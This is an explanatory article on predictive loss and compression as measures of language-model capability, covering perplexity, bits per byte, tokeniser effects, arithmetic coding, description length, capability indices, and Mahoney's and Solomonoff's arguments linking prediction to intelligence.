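# Compression and Predictive Loss as Measures of General Machine Capability

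## What is predictive loss, and in what units is it reported?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Predictive loss, also called log loss or cross-entropy, is a score for those probabilities. To compute it, researchers run the model over a body of text (a corpus), take minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each symbol that actually came next, and average the results. A lower loss means better predictions, and developers train large language models by adjusting them to reduce it.

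A model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits, so predictive loss also measures compression. Some researchers hold that it measures general intelligence too. This idea gained practical importance in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should compare models by predictive loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with Anthropic's own curve and a list of reservations.

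### A short sentence, worked by hand

Language models predict text in tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one together with the space before it. The tokeniser cuts text into tokens and fixes the vocabulary, which is the list of tokens the model can predict.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model that has seen "I" gives the following (invented) probabilities to the words that come next.

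| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Minus natural log (nats) | Minus log base 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 5.64 |

The three values in nats add up to 6.91, and their average, 2.30 nats per token, is the loss. A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. Log-perplexity is another name for this loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss, which here is 10. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 3.32 bits per token, because one nat is about 1.44 bits. The perplexity is still 10, because 2 to the power 3.32 is 10.

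A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens at every step has a perplexity of 10. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of zero, and a model that guessed evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000. Sebastian Raschka cautions in a separate explainer that the "number of choices" reading is only an intuition, since real probabilities vary widely from one position to the next. They vary in this example too, where no position had ten equal candidates.

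Because of the logarithm, the effect of changing a token's probability depends on the ratio between the new and old values. If a better model raised the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.16 and changed nothing else, the average loss would fall to 1.61 and the perplexity would halve. Raising "like" from 0.50 to 1 would reduce the perplexity only to about 8. A model that gives probability zero to even one token that then appears has infinite loss on the whole corpus. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, points out that a model which never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be arbitrarily capable. Nobody builds such a model, but the example shows that loss depends on how well a model predicts every feature of the text, important or not.

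### Why loss per token misleads

A different tokeniser might split "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate". If the model gives "choc" a probability of 0.02 and, for simplicity, "olate" a probability of 1, it assigns the sentence the same probability as before, and the total loss is still 6.91 nats. But that total is now divided by four tokens instead of three, so the loss per token drops from 2.30 to 1.73 and the perplexity from 10 to 5.6, even though the model has not improved.

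The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) bases its conversion between units on the observation that the amount of information in a test text is the same however one segments it. Bytes are the common choice of denominator. A byte is eight bits of storage, and in ordinary English text each letter, space or punctuation mark takes one. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, or, in the form that *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses:

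bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2)

In the chocolate sentence the model spends 9.97 bits on 22 bytes (counting the spaces), which is 0.453 bits per byte under both tokenisers.

The correction can reverse a ranking. Take two invented models, A and B, and a text of one million bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats per token) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Perplexity | 7.39 | 6.05 |
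| Bytes per token | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Tokens in the text | 222,222 | 263,158 |
| Total loss (bits) | about 641,000 | about 683,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Model B is the worse predictor even though it has the lower loss per token and the lower perplexity. Its tokens are shorter, so each one is easier to predict, but it has to predict about 41,000 more of them, and its total loss on the same text is about 42,000 bits higher. According to *Objective vs. Search* (2026), perplexity per token is generally biased against tokenisers that produce shorter sequences.

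Uncompressed text takes 8.0 bits per byte. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) measured how far a megabyte of English news articles from 2026 could be compressed. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, needed 0.80, and the larger Qwen3-14B needed 0.60, though these two figures exclude the size of the models themselves. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, the larger model needed 1.87. Loss depends on both the model and the text, so a loss figure is nearly meaningless unless the corpus is named.

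Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokeniser, although many papers call it "tokeniser-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, using untrained models that spread probability evenly over their vocabularies. A bigger vocabulary raises the loss on each token but covers the text in fewer tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, with the standard method of building a vocabulary by merging frequent neighbours, an untrained model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Untrained models using two released tokenisers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differ by 0.88 bits per byte, which is more than Qwen3-14B's entire score on the news articles.

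A tokeniser's designers build its vocabulary from data and make common strings single tokens, so even an untrained model that gives every token equal probability favours common text. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that the model has learned nothing, but the model and tokeniser together have. They prove that no metric can give its best score only to the true probabilities, give equal scores to equal predictions, and also give equal scores to untrained models with different tokenisers. Bits per byte meets the first two conditions but not the third.

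The head start belongs in the score when the question is which system stores a text in fewer bits. It can mislead someone who wants to know how much a network learned in training, especially when the gap between two models is small. The amount of preceding text a model can see also affects the result. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, note that the common practice of splitting long documents into separate windows favours models with longer windows. Reporting the loss in bits per byte does not correct for this.

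### Held-out text, base models and post-training

A model can reach a very low loss on its training data, the text it learned from, by memorising it, so researchers measure loss on held-out text, which they have kept out of training. *Byte Language Models*, for example, uses 18,523 documents that the makers of the open model OLMo 3 set aside, drawn from web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit, program code and Wikipedia. Researchers can also use text written after the model was finished, as Greene did with news from 2026. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's published figures come from a fixed held-out dataset drawn from its private codebase. Holding text out prevents plain memorisation but does not make the text representative. As Raschka notes, a low loss on news articles does not guarantee a low loss on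 source code or medical writing.

Developers first pretrain a modern model to predict the next token over a very large corpus, which produces a base model. Everything after that is post-training, which includes training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Kaplan describes post-training as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Raschka says that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

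Developers publish losses for base models, but the models people use, and whose exam results make the news, have been through post-training. Ivanov's comparison of loss with capability in 19 open-weight reasoning models therefore had to pair each base model's loss with the test results of the post-trained model made from it. Measuring the post-trained model's loss instead would not solve this problem, because post-training can make a model more useful in conversation without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

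### General capability as a number

"General capability" here means success over a wide range of tasks. Measuring it starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A model's result on such a task is a downstream score. The simplest summary is the average of a model's scores across benchmarks.

Such averages depend on how the test is run and scored. Biderman and colleagues ran the same models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with two common styles of prompt. Changing the style raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, averaging over questions instead of subjects changes the result by several percentage points. A benchmark also stops distinguishing the best models once they all score near 100%.

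A capability index tries to get round the wearing-out by fitting one number per model to its results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI then fits all of them together so that they match the observed scores as well as possible under this formula:

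expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model that moves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

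Epoch AI sets the index's scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and positioning every other model relative to those two. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, likens the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, so a rise of 15 points need not mean the same thing at the top as at the bottom. Loss has the advantage that a bit is the same size everywhere on the scale, but nobody has a table that converts bits into abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who responded to OpenAI's figures by remarking that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value of the loss.

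### Three claims about loss

People who call loss a measure of intelligence may mean any of three things, and the evidence each would need is quite different.

The most modest claim is that within one family of models, trained in a similar way and measured on the same held-out text, those with lower loss tend to be more capable. Kaplan, who doubts that loss is a good basis for limits on development, accepts something close to this and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that the change in loss within a family matters most at first. Losses within a family may still be in different units, because a developer can change the tokeniser midway, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

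Pachocki's proposal to compare developers would need a stronger claim, that loss allows a fair comparison between any two models, whoever made them. Converting loss to bits per byte solves only part of the problem. One developer may have trained on far more text resembling the test corpus than another, and the two may gain very different amounts from post-training. Mowshowitz raises both issues and says that pretraining loss alone misses "at least half the picture".

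The strongest claim is that intelligence is the ability to predict or compress text well. Someone who accepts this definition could maintain that a model with lower loss is more intelligent even if it is worse at most tasks, and that the tasks are a poor test. Anyone holding a weaker claim would have to admit in that case that loss had failed as a measure. Pachocki claims only that today's methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, which is a claim about where the intelligence originates. Schaeffer and Koyejo reject the definition as a general account. They conjecture that compression is a good proxy for intelligence only when a model's predictions are already close to the true probabilities of the data, and that otherwise what matters is the ability to pick out the right continuation from plausible wrong ones.

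## Why are prediction and compression the same problem?

In the chocolate example, the model needed 9.97 bits for everything after "I". Someone who has the model can store those three words in a slightly larger file, 11 bits, and recover them without error. Conversely, someone who has a good compressor can get probabilities from it.

No program can shorten every file. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a program that shortened them all would have to turn two different files into the same output, and there would be no way to tell which one to restore. Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, calculates that a compressor can shorten fewer than 0.4% of files by one byte or more. A compressor therefore works well only if the files it shortens are the ones it usually receives. Mahoney divides every compressor into a model, which estimates how likely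 each symbol is, and a coder, which turns likely symbols into short strings of bits. Good coders have existed for decades, so nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the probabilities.

### From predictor to compressor

If a source produces the letters a, b and c at random with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a suitable code writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. This code is prefix-free, meaning no codeword is the beginning of another, so the recipient always knows where each letter ends. A letter with probability p has a codeword −log₂ p bits long, and the average is 1.5 bits per letter.

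No code can do better. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved the source coding theorem: for a source with probabilities p, the average length of a prefix-free code cannot be less than the entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and some code comes within one bit of it.

The sender seldom knows p and must build the code from a model's probabilities, q. The average length the sender can expect is then the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x), which is the model's predictive loss in bits. Suppose the model wrongly gives a and b a probability of 1/4 each and c a probability of 1/2. The matching code writes a as 10, b as 11 and c as 0, and its average length on the real source is 1.75 bits. Of these, 1.5 bits are the source's entropy, which no predictor could remove, and the other 0.25 bits are excess loss, which a better predictor would reduce.

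A better coder saves very little compared with a better model. Mahoney gives the example of coding the digits of pi with a model that assigns every digit a probability of 0.1. The theorem sets a minimum of 3.322 bits per digit for this model. Coding the digits one at a time takes 3.4 bits each, coding them in pairs takes 3.36, and coding them in threes takes 3.325. A better model could save nearly all of these bits, because a short program can compute the digits of pi.

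Codes that encode each symbol separately waste space because every codeword has a whole number of bits, and the waste is worst when the predictions are good. A symbol with a probability of 0.9 should take about 0.15 bits, but its codeword needs at least one. Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the message is "cat", and the model gives "c" a probability of 1/2, then "a" 1/4, then "t" 1/8. The encoder and decoder use the same model, and both are given the message length of three letters. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the letters in alphabetical order, giving each a part as long as its probability. If "a" and "b" together have a probability of 1/4, then "c" gets the part from 1/4 to 3/4. The encoder divides that part using the probabilities for the second letter, keeps the part for "a", and does the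 same for "t".

| Letter | Probability | Total probability of earlier letters in the alphabet | Interval after this letter | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 |
| a | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 |
| t | 1/8 | 5/8 | 21/64 to 22/64 | 1/64 |

The width of the final interval is the product of the three probabilities, 1/64, and −log₂(1/64) is 6. In binary, 21/64 is 0.010101. Every number that starts with those digits lies inside the final interval, so the encoder sends the six bits 010101. The decoder finds that 21/64 lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so it outputs c, then repeats the encoder's subdivisions to find a and t.

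The interval here matches a six-bit string exactly, but usually it won't. If the letters before t had a total probability of 0.6 instead of 5/8, the interval would run from 20.8/64 to 21.8/64. No six-bit string would fit inside it, so the encoder would need seven bits. In general, a message to which the model gives probability P takes less than −log₂ P + 2 bits. The overhead of less than two bits applies once to the whole message, however long it is. Qwen3-14B needed about 600,000 bits for Greene's megabyte of news, so two more make no practical difference.

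A model's total loss on a text, in bits, is the size of the compressed file if the recipient already has the model. Training a language model to reduce its loss therefore also trains it to compress.

### From compressor to predictor

To go the other way, imagine tossing a fair coin over and over and writing down the results as bits. The chance that the string begins with a particular codeword of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). If the code is prefix-free, the string cannot begin with two different codewords, so these chances add up to at most 1:

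Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1

Let ℓ(x) be the number of bits a uniquely decodable code uses for text x, and let q(x) = 2^(−ℓ(x)). By the Kraft inequality, the values q(x) sum to at most 1, so they can be read as probabilities. A text that takes 6 bits gets a probability of 1/64, and one that takes 7 bits gets 1/128. If the total is less than 1, scaling up all the probabilities improves the predictions. The inequality also implies that no code has an average length below the entropy H(p), where p is the true distribution of texts. Since ln z ≤ z − 1, we have Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ q − 1 ≤ 0, and rearranging shows that the average codelength is at least H(p).

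*Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) uses a compressor to predict the next symbol. The method compresses the text so far with each possible next symbol added, then compares the lengths. If adding "e" lengthens the output by 2 bits and adding "q" lengthens it by 9, the predicted probability of "e" is 2⁷, or 128, times that of "q".

The method works to some extent even with gzip, which contains no neural network. gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy within the previous 32 kilobytes. In *Can gzip be a language model?*, Barry (2026) gave it about 30,000 bytes of Shakespeare and a speaker's name, then searched for the continuation that compressed best. Choosing one byte at a time failed because gzip's output is always a whole number of bytes. Most candidates therefore tied, and a one-byte difference in length would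 have corresponded to a 256-fold difference in probability. Barry's program instead keeps the 32 best partial continuations and extends them to 24 bytes before choosing. It produced speakers' names in capitals, plausible line breaks and phrases such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel". Barry says in *gzipt*, the code posted under the name nathanrs, that the sample is somewhat better than usual.

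### Who pays for the model?

So far, the recipient has already had the model. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) considers the case where Alice wants to send data to Bob, who does not have her trained model.

If Bob has the model, the codelength is the total loss. If he doesn't, Alice can send the model's parameters first and then the data, compressed with the model. This is a two-part code, and its length is the size of the model plus the total loss.

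Alice can also avoid sending the parameters by using a prequential code. She and Bob start with identical untrained models and the same training program. Alice compresses the first batch of data with the untrained model, which predicts it badly. Bob decodes the batch, and both of them train on it, so their models remain identical. Alice then compresses the second batch with the slightly better model, and so on until all the data is sent. The codelength is the sum of the losses on each batch when it was sent, plus the small length of the training program. The sum of the losses is the area under the training loss curve.

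These codes can rank the same two models differently. In this invented example, Alice wants to send 1,000 megabytes of text, and each parameter takes two bytes.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 million | 500 million |
| Size of the model | 20 MB | 1,000 MB |
| Codelength if Bob has the trained model | 150 MB | **100 MB** |
| Two-part codelength | **170 MB** | 1,100 MB |
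| Prequential codelength | 165 MB | **150 MB** |

The large model predicts better, so it gives the shorter message if Bob already has it. Under the two-part code, its message is much longer than the small model's, and Alice would do better to send the text uncompressed. Under the prequential code, the large model again gives the shorter message, but by a smaller margin, because it takes longer to learn and its early mistakes add to the message's length.

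On a shorter text, it could lose the lead because of those mistakes. Blier and Ollivier saw this delay when they used networks to encode the labels of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. After about 1,000 pictures, one large network predicted new labels better than a guess that gave all ten categories equal odds. Its total codelength didn't fall below that of guessing until 5,000 pictures.

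Greene found that Qwen3-14B compressed the news better than Qwen3-0.6B, but only when the size of the models was ignored. When Greene counted each parameter as one byte, the larger model needed about 112,000 bits per byte of text and the smaller one about 4,800. The parameters take up the same space however long the text is, so they add less per byte as the text grows. Greene estimates that the smaller model would start to compress better than zstd, a conventional compressor, at about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text. By the same arithmetic, the 14B model would need roughly 530 gigabytes to beat the 0.6B one.

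Counting the model's size prevents someone from putting the whole text inside the decompression program and claiming to have compressed it to nothing. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress Wikipedia text, counts the decompressor's size for this reason. But a two-part codelength depends heavily on the notation for the parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this the main problem with such codes, since the same model can be short in one notation and very long in another.

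Blier and Ollivier measured how many bits it takes to send the 50,000 CIFAR10 labels. Without a model, it takes 166,000 bits. For a network that classified about 93% of new pictures correctly, the parameters alone took more than 428 million bits in the standard format, and more than 14 million with a published method for shrinking networks, so sending the parameters gave no compression. With a prequential code, a network of the same accuracy needed only 45,300 bits, about a quarter of the number needed without a model, so most of the bits in the parameters had little to do with what the network had learned.

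The prequential code is also wasteful, because it has to reproduce the training data exactly, including details that no model could predict. Researchers therefore often subtract the codelength of the same data under the finished model and treat the remainder as the information in the model. In the invented example, this gives 15 megabytes for the small model and 50 for the large one, far less than the 1,000 megabytes of parameters in the large model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a simple model, on this measure, as one that is learned quickly.

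Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, object that the remainder is only an estimate, because nobody can rebuild the model from that many bits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, partly justify the estimate by proving that the remainder is, on average, an upper bound on one measure of the model's description length, as long as the network fits its training labels almost perfectly.

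Qiu and colleagues' method produces a code for the model. A "student" model generates samples, a stronger "teacher" selects which ones the student trains on, and the code records only the teacher's selections. Recording them takes few bits when the two models' predictions nearly match. The code comes to about one bit per parameter for language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data. Qiu and colleagues also found that, among models with the same loss, the larger ones compressed to smaller sizes, the opposite of the order parameter counts would give.

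Published losses on held-out text don't count the size of the model. This is reasonable because holding text out, like counting the model's size, prevents a model from scoring well by storing the test text. Qwen3-14B could not have stored Greene's news articles, which were newer than the model, so its lower loss does show better prediction. Its enormous two-part codelength, which includes the model's size, shows only that it would be a very inefficient way to send a single megabyte.

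### A text model on images and speech

The best-known demonstration of language models as compressors is the 2023 paper by Delétang and colleagues. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech, and cut them into 2,048-byte pieces. They then compressed the pieces with arithmetic coding, using the predictions of Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained on text. For comparison, they also tested conventional compressors, including PNG for images and FLAC for sound, and a small network trained only on Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

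| | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| Specialised format | – | 58.5 (PNG) | 30.3 (FLAC) |
| Small network (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Small network, counting its size | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its size | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla (43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech) than its detailed results do. By either set of figures, the text model compressed images and sound better than formats designed for them.

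The Wikipedia result is the least impressive of the three, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and the model may have memorized some of it. Images and speech are a better test because Chinchilla's developers had not trained it on either, so it had to pick up the patterns from the earlier bytes of each piece. The small network could not do this and more than doubled the size of the files. The comparison does not show whether model size or breadth of training made the difference, because Chinchilla had far more of both.

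The order reversed once Delétang and colleagues counted the parameters as part of the compressed size. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which made its compressed files about 140 times as large as the originals, and gzip beat it on all three kinds of data. On Wikipedia, the small network now came first. In further tests with small networks, the researchers found that each amount of data had its own best model size, beyond which extra parameters added more bytes than they saved.

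### Compressors with limited computing time

The results so far look lopsided. Language models make excellent compressors, but compressors make poor language models. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, ask how exact the equivalence is when every program involved has to run in a reasonable time. (Formally, its running time may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the text.)

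Their answer depends on whether the compressor preserves order. An order-preserving, or monotone, compressor produces files that sort in the same dictionary order as the original texts. Arithmetic coding does this because it lays out the alphabet in order at each step. For example, "cat" comes before "cow", so its interval lies further to the left.

For monotone compressors, the equivalence holds to within 2 bits. If a predictor's expected loss on a whole text is δ bits above the entropy, one can build a monotone compressor whose average codelength is at most δ + 2 bits above the entropy. Conversely, given a monotone compressor that is δ bits above the entropy, one can build a predictor whose expected loss is at most δ bits above it. The extra 2 bits are the overhead of arithmetic coding, which applies to the whole text, not to each token.

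To build the predictor, we again use coin tosses, feeding them to the decompressor as random bits. A text with an ℓ-bit codeword then comes out with probability at least 2^(−ℓ). The probability that "t" follows "ca" is the share of random strings that decode to texts beginning with "cat", divided by the share that decode to texts beginning with "ca". In the worked example, the intervals for "cat" and "ca" have widths of 1/64 and 1/8, so "t" has probability 1/8. All the texts beginning with "ca" are adjacent in dictionary order. If the compressor preserves that order, the random strings that produce them are adjacent too, and a program can quickly find both ends of the block by repeatedly halving the range. If the compressor did not preserve order, the strings could be scattered anywhere, and counting them could take impossibly long.

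Delétang and colleagues' method needs no particular order, but it can make an error at every symbol. Mazor and colleagues give the example of a source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Codelengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio between the two predicted probabilities must be a power of two, which 0.6 to 0.4 is not. The best available ratio, 2 to 1, wastes about 0.014 bits per symbol, or 14,000 bits over a million symbols.

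If one-way functions exist, as cryptographers believe, even a cleverer method would not work for every compressor. A program can compute these functions quickly but cannot feasibly reverse them. Their existence implies that there are also pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no fast program can tell from random bits. Mazor and colleagues use a generator that turns a seed of n bits into 2n bits, and consider texts that consist of this output followed by the seed. A compressor can store only the seed, because the decompressor can recover the rest by running the generator. The compressed text is then n bits long, which is exactly the entropy of these texts.

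A fast next-token predictor has to predict the generator's output before it sees the seed. The output looks random to it, so it loses about one bit on each of those 2n bits. Its total loss is therefore at least about 2n bits, twice the codelength, and the excess grows in proportion to the length of the text. The compressor avoids this excess because it can read the whole text before it writes anything. It does not preserve the order of the texts, because sorting them by the generator's output gives a quite different order from sorting them by seed.

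The converse also holds. If no functions are one-way, even in the weaker "infinitely-often" sense, and some fast program can generate texts from the source, then anyone can turn a fast compressor into a fast predictor that is nearly as good, whether or not the compressor preserves order. A function is one-way infinitely often if it is hard to reverse at infinitely many input lengths, though perhaps not at all large ones. The order-preserving condition is therefore necessary if and only if infinitely-often one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, but modern cryptography relies on one-way functions.

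A fast compressor may use a pattern that no fast next-token predictor can. With unlimited time the difference would disappear, because a predictor could try every possible seed until one matched. A low loss guarantees good compression, but a text with a high loss may still have structure that a fast program could exploit.

It is unclear how much this gap matters for ordinary text. Mazor and colleagues think it explains why compressors have been such poor predictors. They use an artificial source to prove that the gap can arise, but they give no estimate for English or computer code. gzip generates text poorly for two more obvious reasons, its whole-byte output and its memory of only 32 kilobytes.

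## Why would better prediction require more intelligence?

A predictor can often get the next word right from familiarity with common phrases, but some words are harder to predict. Suppose a text contains "47 × 86 =" and then the answer, 4042. If a predictor can tell only that a four-digit number comes next, and gives all 9,000 of them equal probability, its loss on the answer is 13.1 bits. If it can also work out the last digit and estimate the first, 100 candidates remain and the loss is 6.6 bits. If it can multiply, the loss is close to zero.

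At the end of a detective story with eight suspects, a predictor that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of 3 bits on the murderer's name. If it can identify the murderer from the clues, its loss is close to zero.

The argument that better prediction requires more intelligence starts from the fact that text records what people know and have worked out. To reach the lowest possible loss, a model must match the probabilities of the process that produced the text, and human reasoning is part of that process. A model whose loss keeps falling towards this minimum must therefore eventually match the results of that reasoning, whether or not it reasons in the same way.

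A reader who understands more can recover more of the words deleted from a text. Marcus Hutter's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* for the Human Knowledge Compression Contest (the Hutter Prize) illustrates this with a passage about HTML and XML documents that has twelve words missing. Someone who knew no English could guess that "HTML" and "XML" belong before "documents", because they appeared there earlier. A reader of English could also supply "represented" and "two", which take some grasp of grammar and counting, but only an expert in markup languages could supply "attribute values".

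Not all knowledge gets into text. Hutter replies that anything a person can demonstrate in writing can plausibly be learned from writing, and cites the deaf and blind author Helen Keller. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) gives a similar example of a blind person who knows the colour of the sky from being told. Mahoney grants that nobody learns to swim or to recognise a face from text, but doubts that a written test could examine those skills. This reply limits the claim to the kinds of intelligence that show up in writing.

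Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. A writer can produce "8051 = 83 × 97" by multiplying two primes and putting the product first, but a predictor given 8051 has to factor it to predict the rest. Artificial texts that put a pseudorandom string before its seed are an extreme case.

However, a predictor may do well without the ability that the text seems to require. It could guess the murderer by knowing that the obvious suspect in this genre is rarely guilty. Such shortcuts fail in some stories, so a model would still have to solve the case to remove all the excess loss, but it can reduce its loss a long way with shortcuts alone. Solving the case also adds very little, since saving 3 bits in a novel of 500,000 bytes lowers the loss by only 0.000006 bits per byte.

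The argument is therefore about the limit, and it does not tell anyone what a given drop in loss will bring.

### Mahoney's route to the Turing test

Mahoney claims more specifically that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Mahoney begins with speech recognition. Given a sound x, the program searches for the text s that maximises P(x|s) × P(s), the probability of the sound given the text times the probability of the text itself. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound nearly the same, so P(x|s) hardly distinguishes them. P(s) has to reflect that people are much more likely to say the first. Translation, reading printed pages and compression all need the same P(s). Mahoney calls text compression "AI-hard", meaning that solving it would also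 solve the other problems of reading and writing text.

People must have P in their heads in some form, Mahoney argues, since P is by definition the distribution of what they say and write. For the Turing test, Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P, and that the judge can recognise an answer that departs from it. Now suppose a machine can compute P(s) for every possible string s. If q is the dialogue so far, ending in a question, the probability of an answer a is

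P(a|q) = P(qa) ÷ P(q)

where qa is the dialogue followed by the answer. If q has a probability of one in a billion, and q followed by "yes" has a probability of one in four billion, the machine should say "yes" a quarter of the time. Its answers then have exactly the same distribution as the person's, and the judge can only guess.

Mahoney says that dropping either assumption helps the machine. If people differ in how they would answer, the judge has to tolerate some variation. If the judge overlooks unlikely answers, the machine can give more of them without being detected.

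The algebra is sound, but the argument is weakest where it assumes that the machine can compute P(s) for *every* string. A real compressor has a low average loss, which weights each text by how often it occurs, but the judge may ask anything. If one kind of question comes up once in a million exchanges and a model loses 10 extra bits each time, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits per exchange, yet a judge who asks that question may expose the model at once. The corpus causes a similar problem. An encyclopedia contains very little conversation, so a program could compress it very well and still assign poor probabilities to dialogue.

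Even an ideal predictor of human text would have to predict human mistakes. If one writer in ten gets 47 × 86 wrong, the predictor must give wrong answers a total probability of 1/10, and a machine that sampled its answers from those probabilities would be wrong as often as people are. These errors wouldn't stop it from passing the Turing test, but they show that a predictor with lower loss is not necessarily right more often.

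### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Mahoney's machine already has the right probabilities. Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of induction concerns a predictor that has to learn them from the text.

The previous section fed coin tosses to a decompressor to turn codelengths into probabilities. Solomonoff's predictor does this with a universal computer, which can run any program. Its probability for a text x is the chance that a random program prints something beginning with x:

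M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum is over programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out those that only add unread bits to a shorter one, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Short programs dominate the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains. Here K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x.

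This makes Occam's razor precise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of someone who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. Anyone would expect the next number to be 4, though it could be 5 if the street followed the prime numbers. M also favours 4, because a program that counts is shorter than one that finds primes.

Suppose a source produces bits with true probabilities μ, and the shortest program that computes μ is K(μ) bits long. Solomonoff proved a limit on M's total error, which *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states as

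Σ Sₙ ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 ÷ 2

Here Sₙ is the expected squared difference between M's probability that the nth bit is 0 and the true probability. The sum over infinitely many bits is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

The proof uses predictive loss. Apart from a constant that depends on the choice of computer, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every text x, because the program for μ contributes to the mixture. Taking logarithms shows that M's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the text is. For each bit, twice the squared difference between M's probability and μ's is at most the expected excess loss in nats, by a standard inequality. Summing over all the bits gives Solomonoff's bound.

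Nobody knows K(μ) for human writing. If it were a million bits, M's excess loss on a gigabyte of text would be at most 0.001 bits per byte. If it were 10 billion bits, the bound would be 10 bits per byte, which is more than the 8 bits per byte that uncompressed text takes up.

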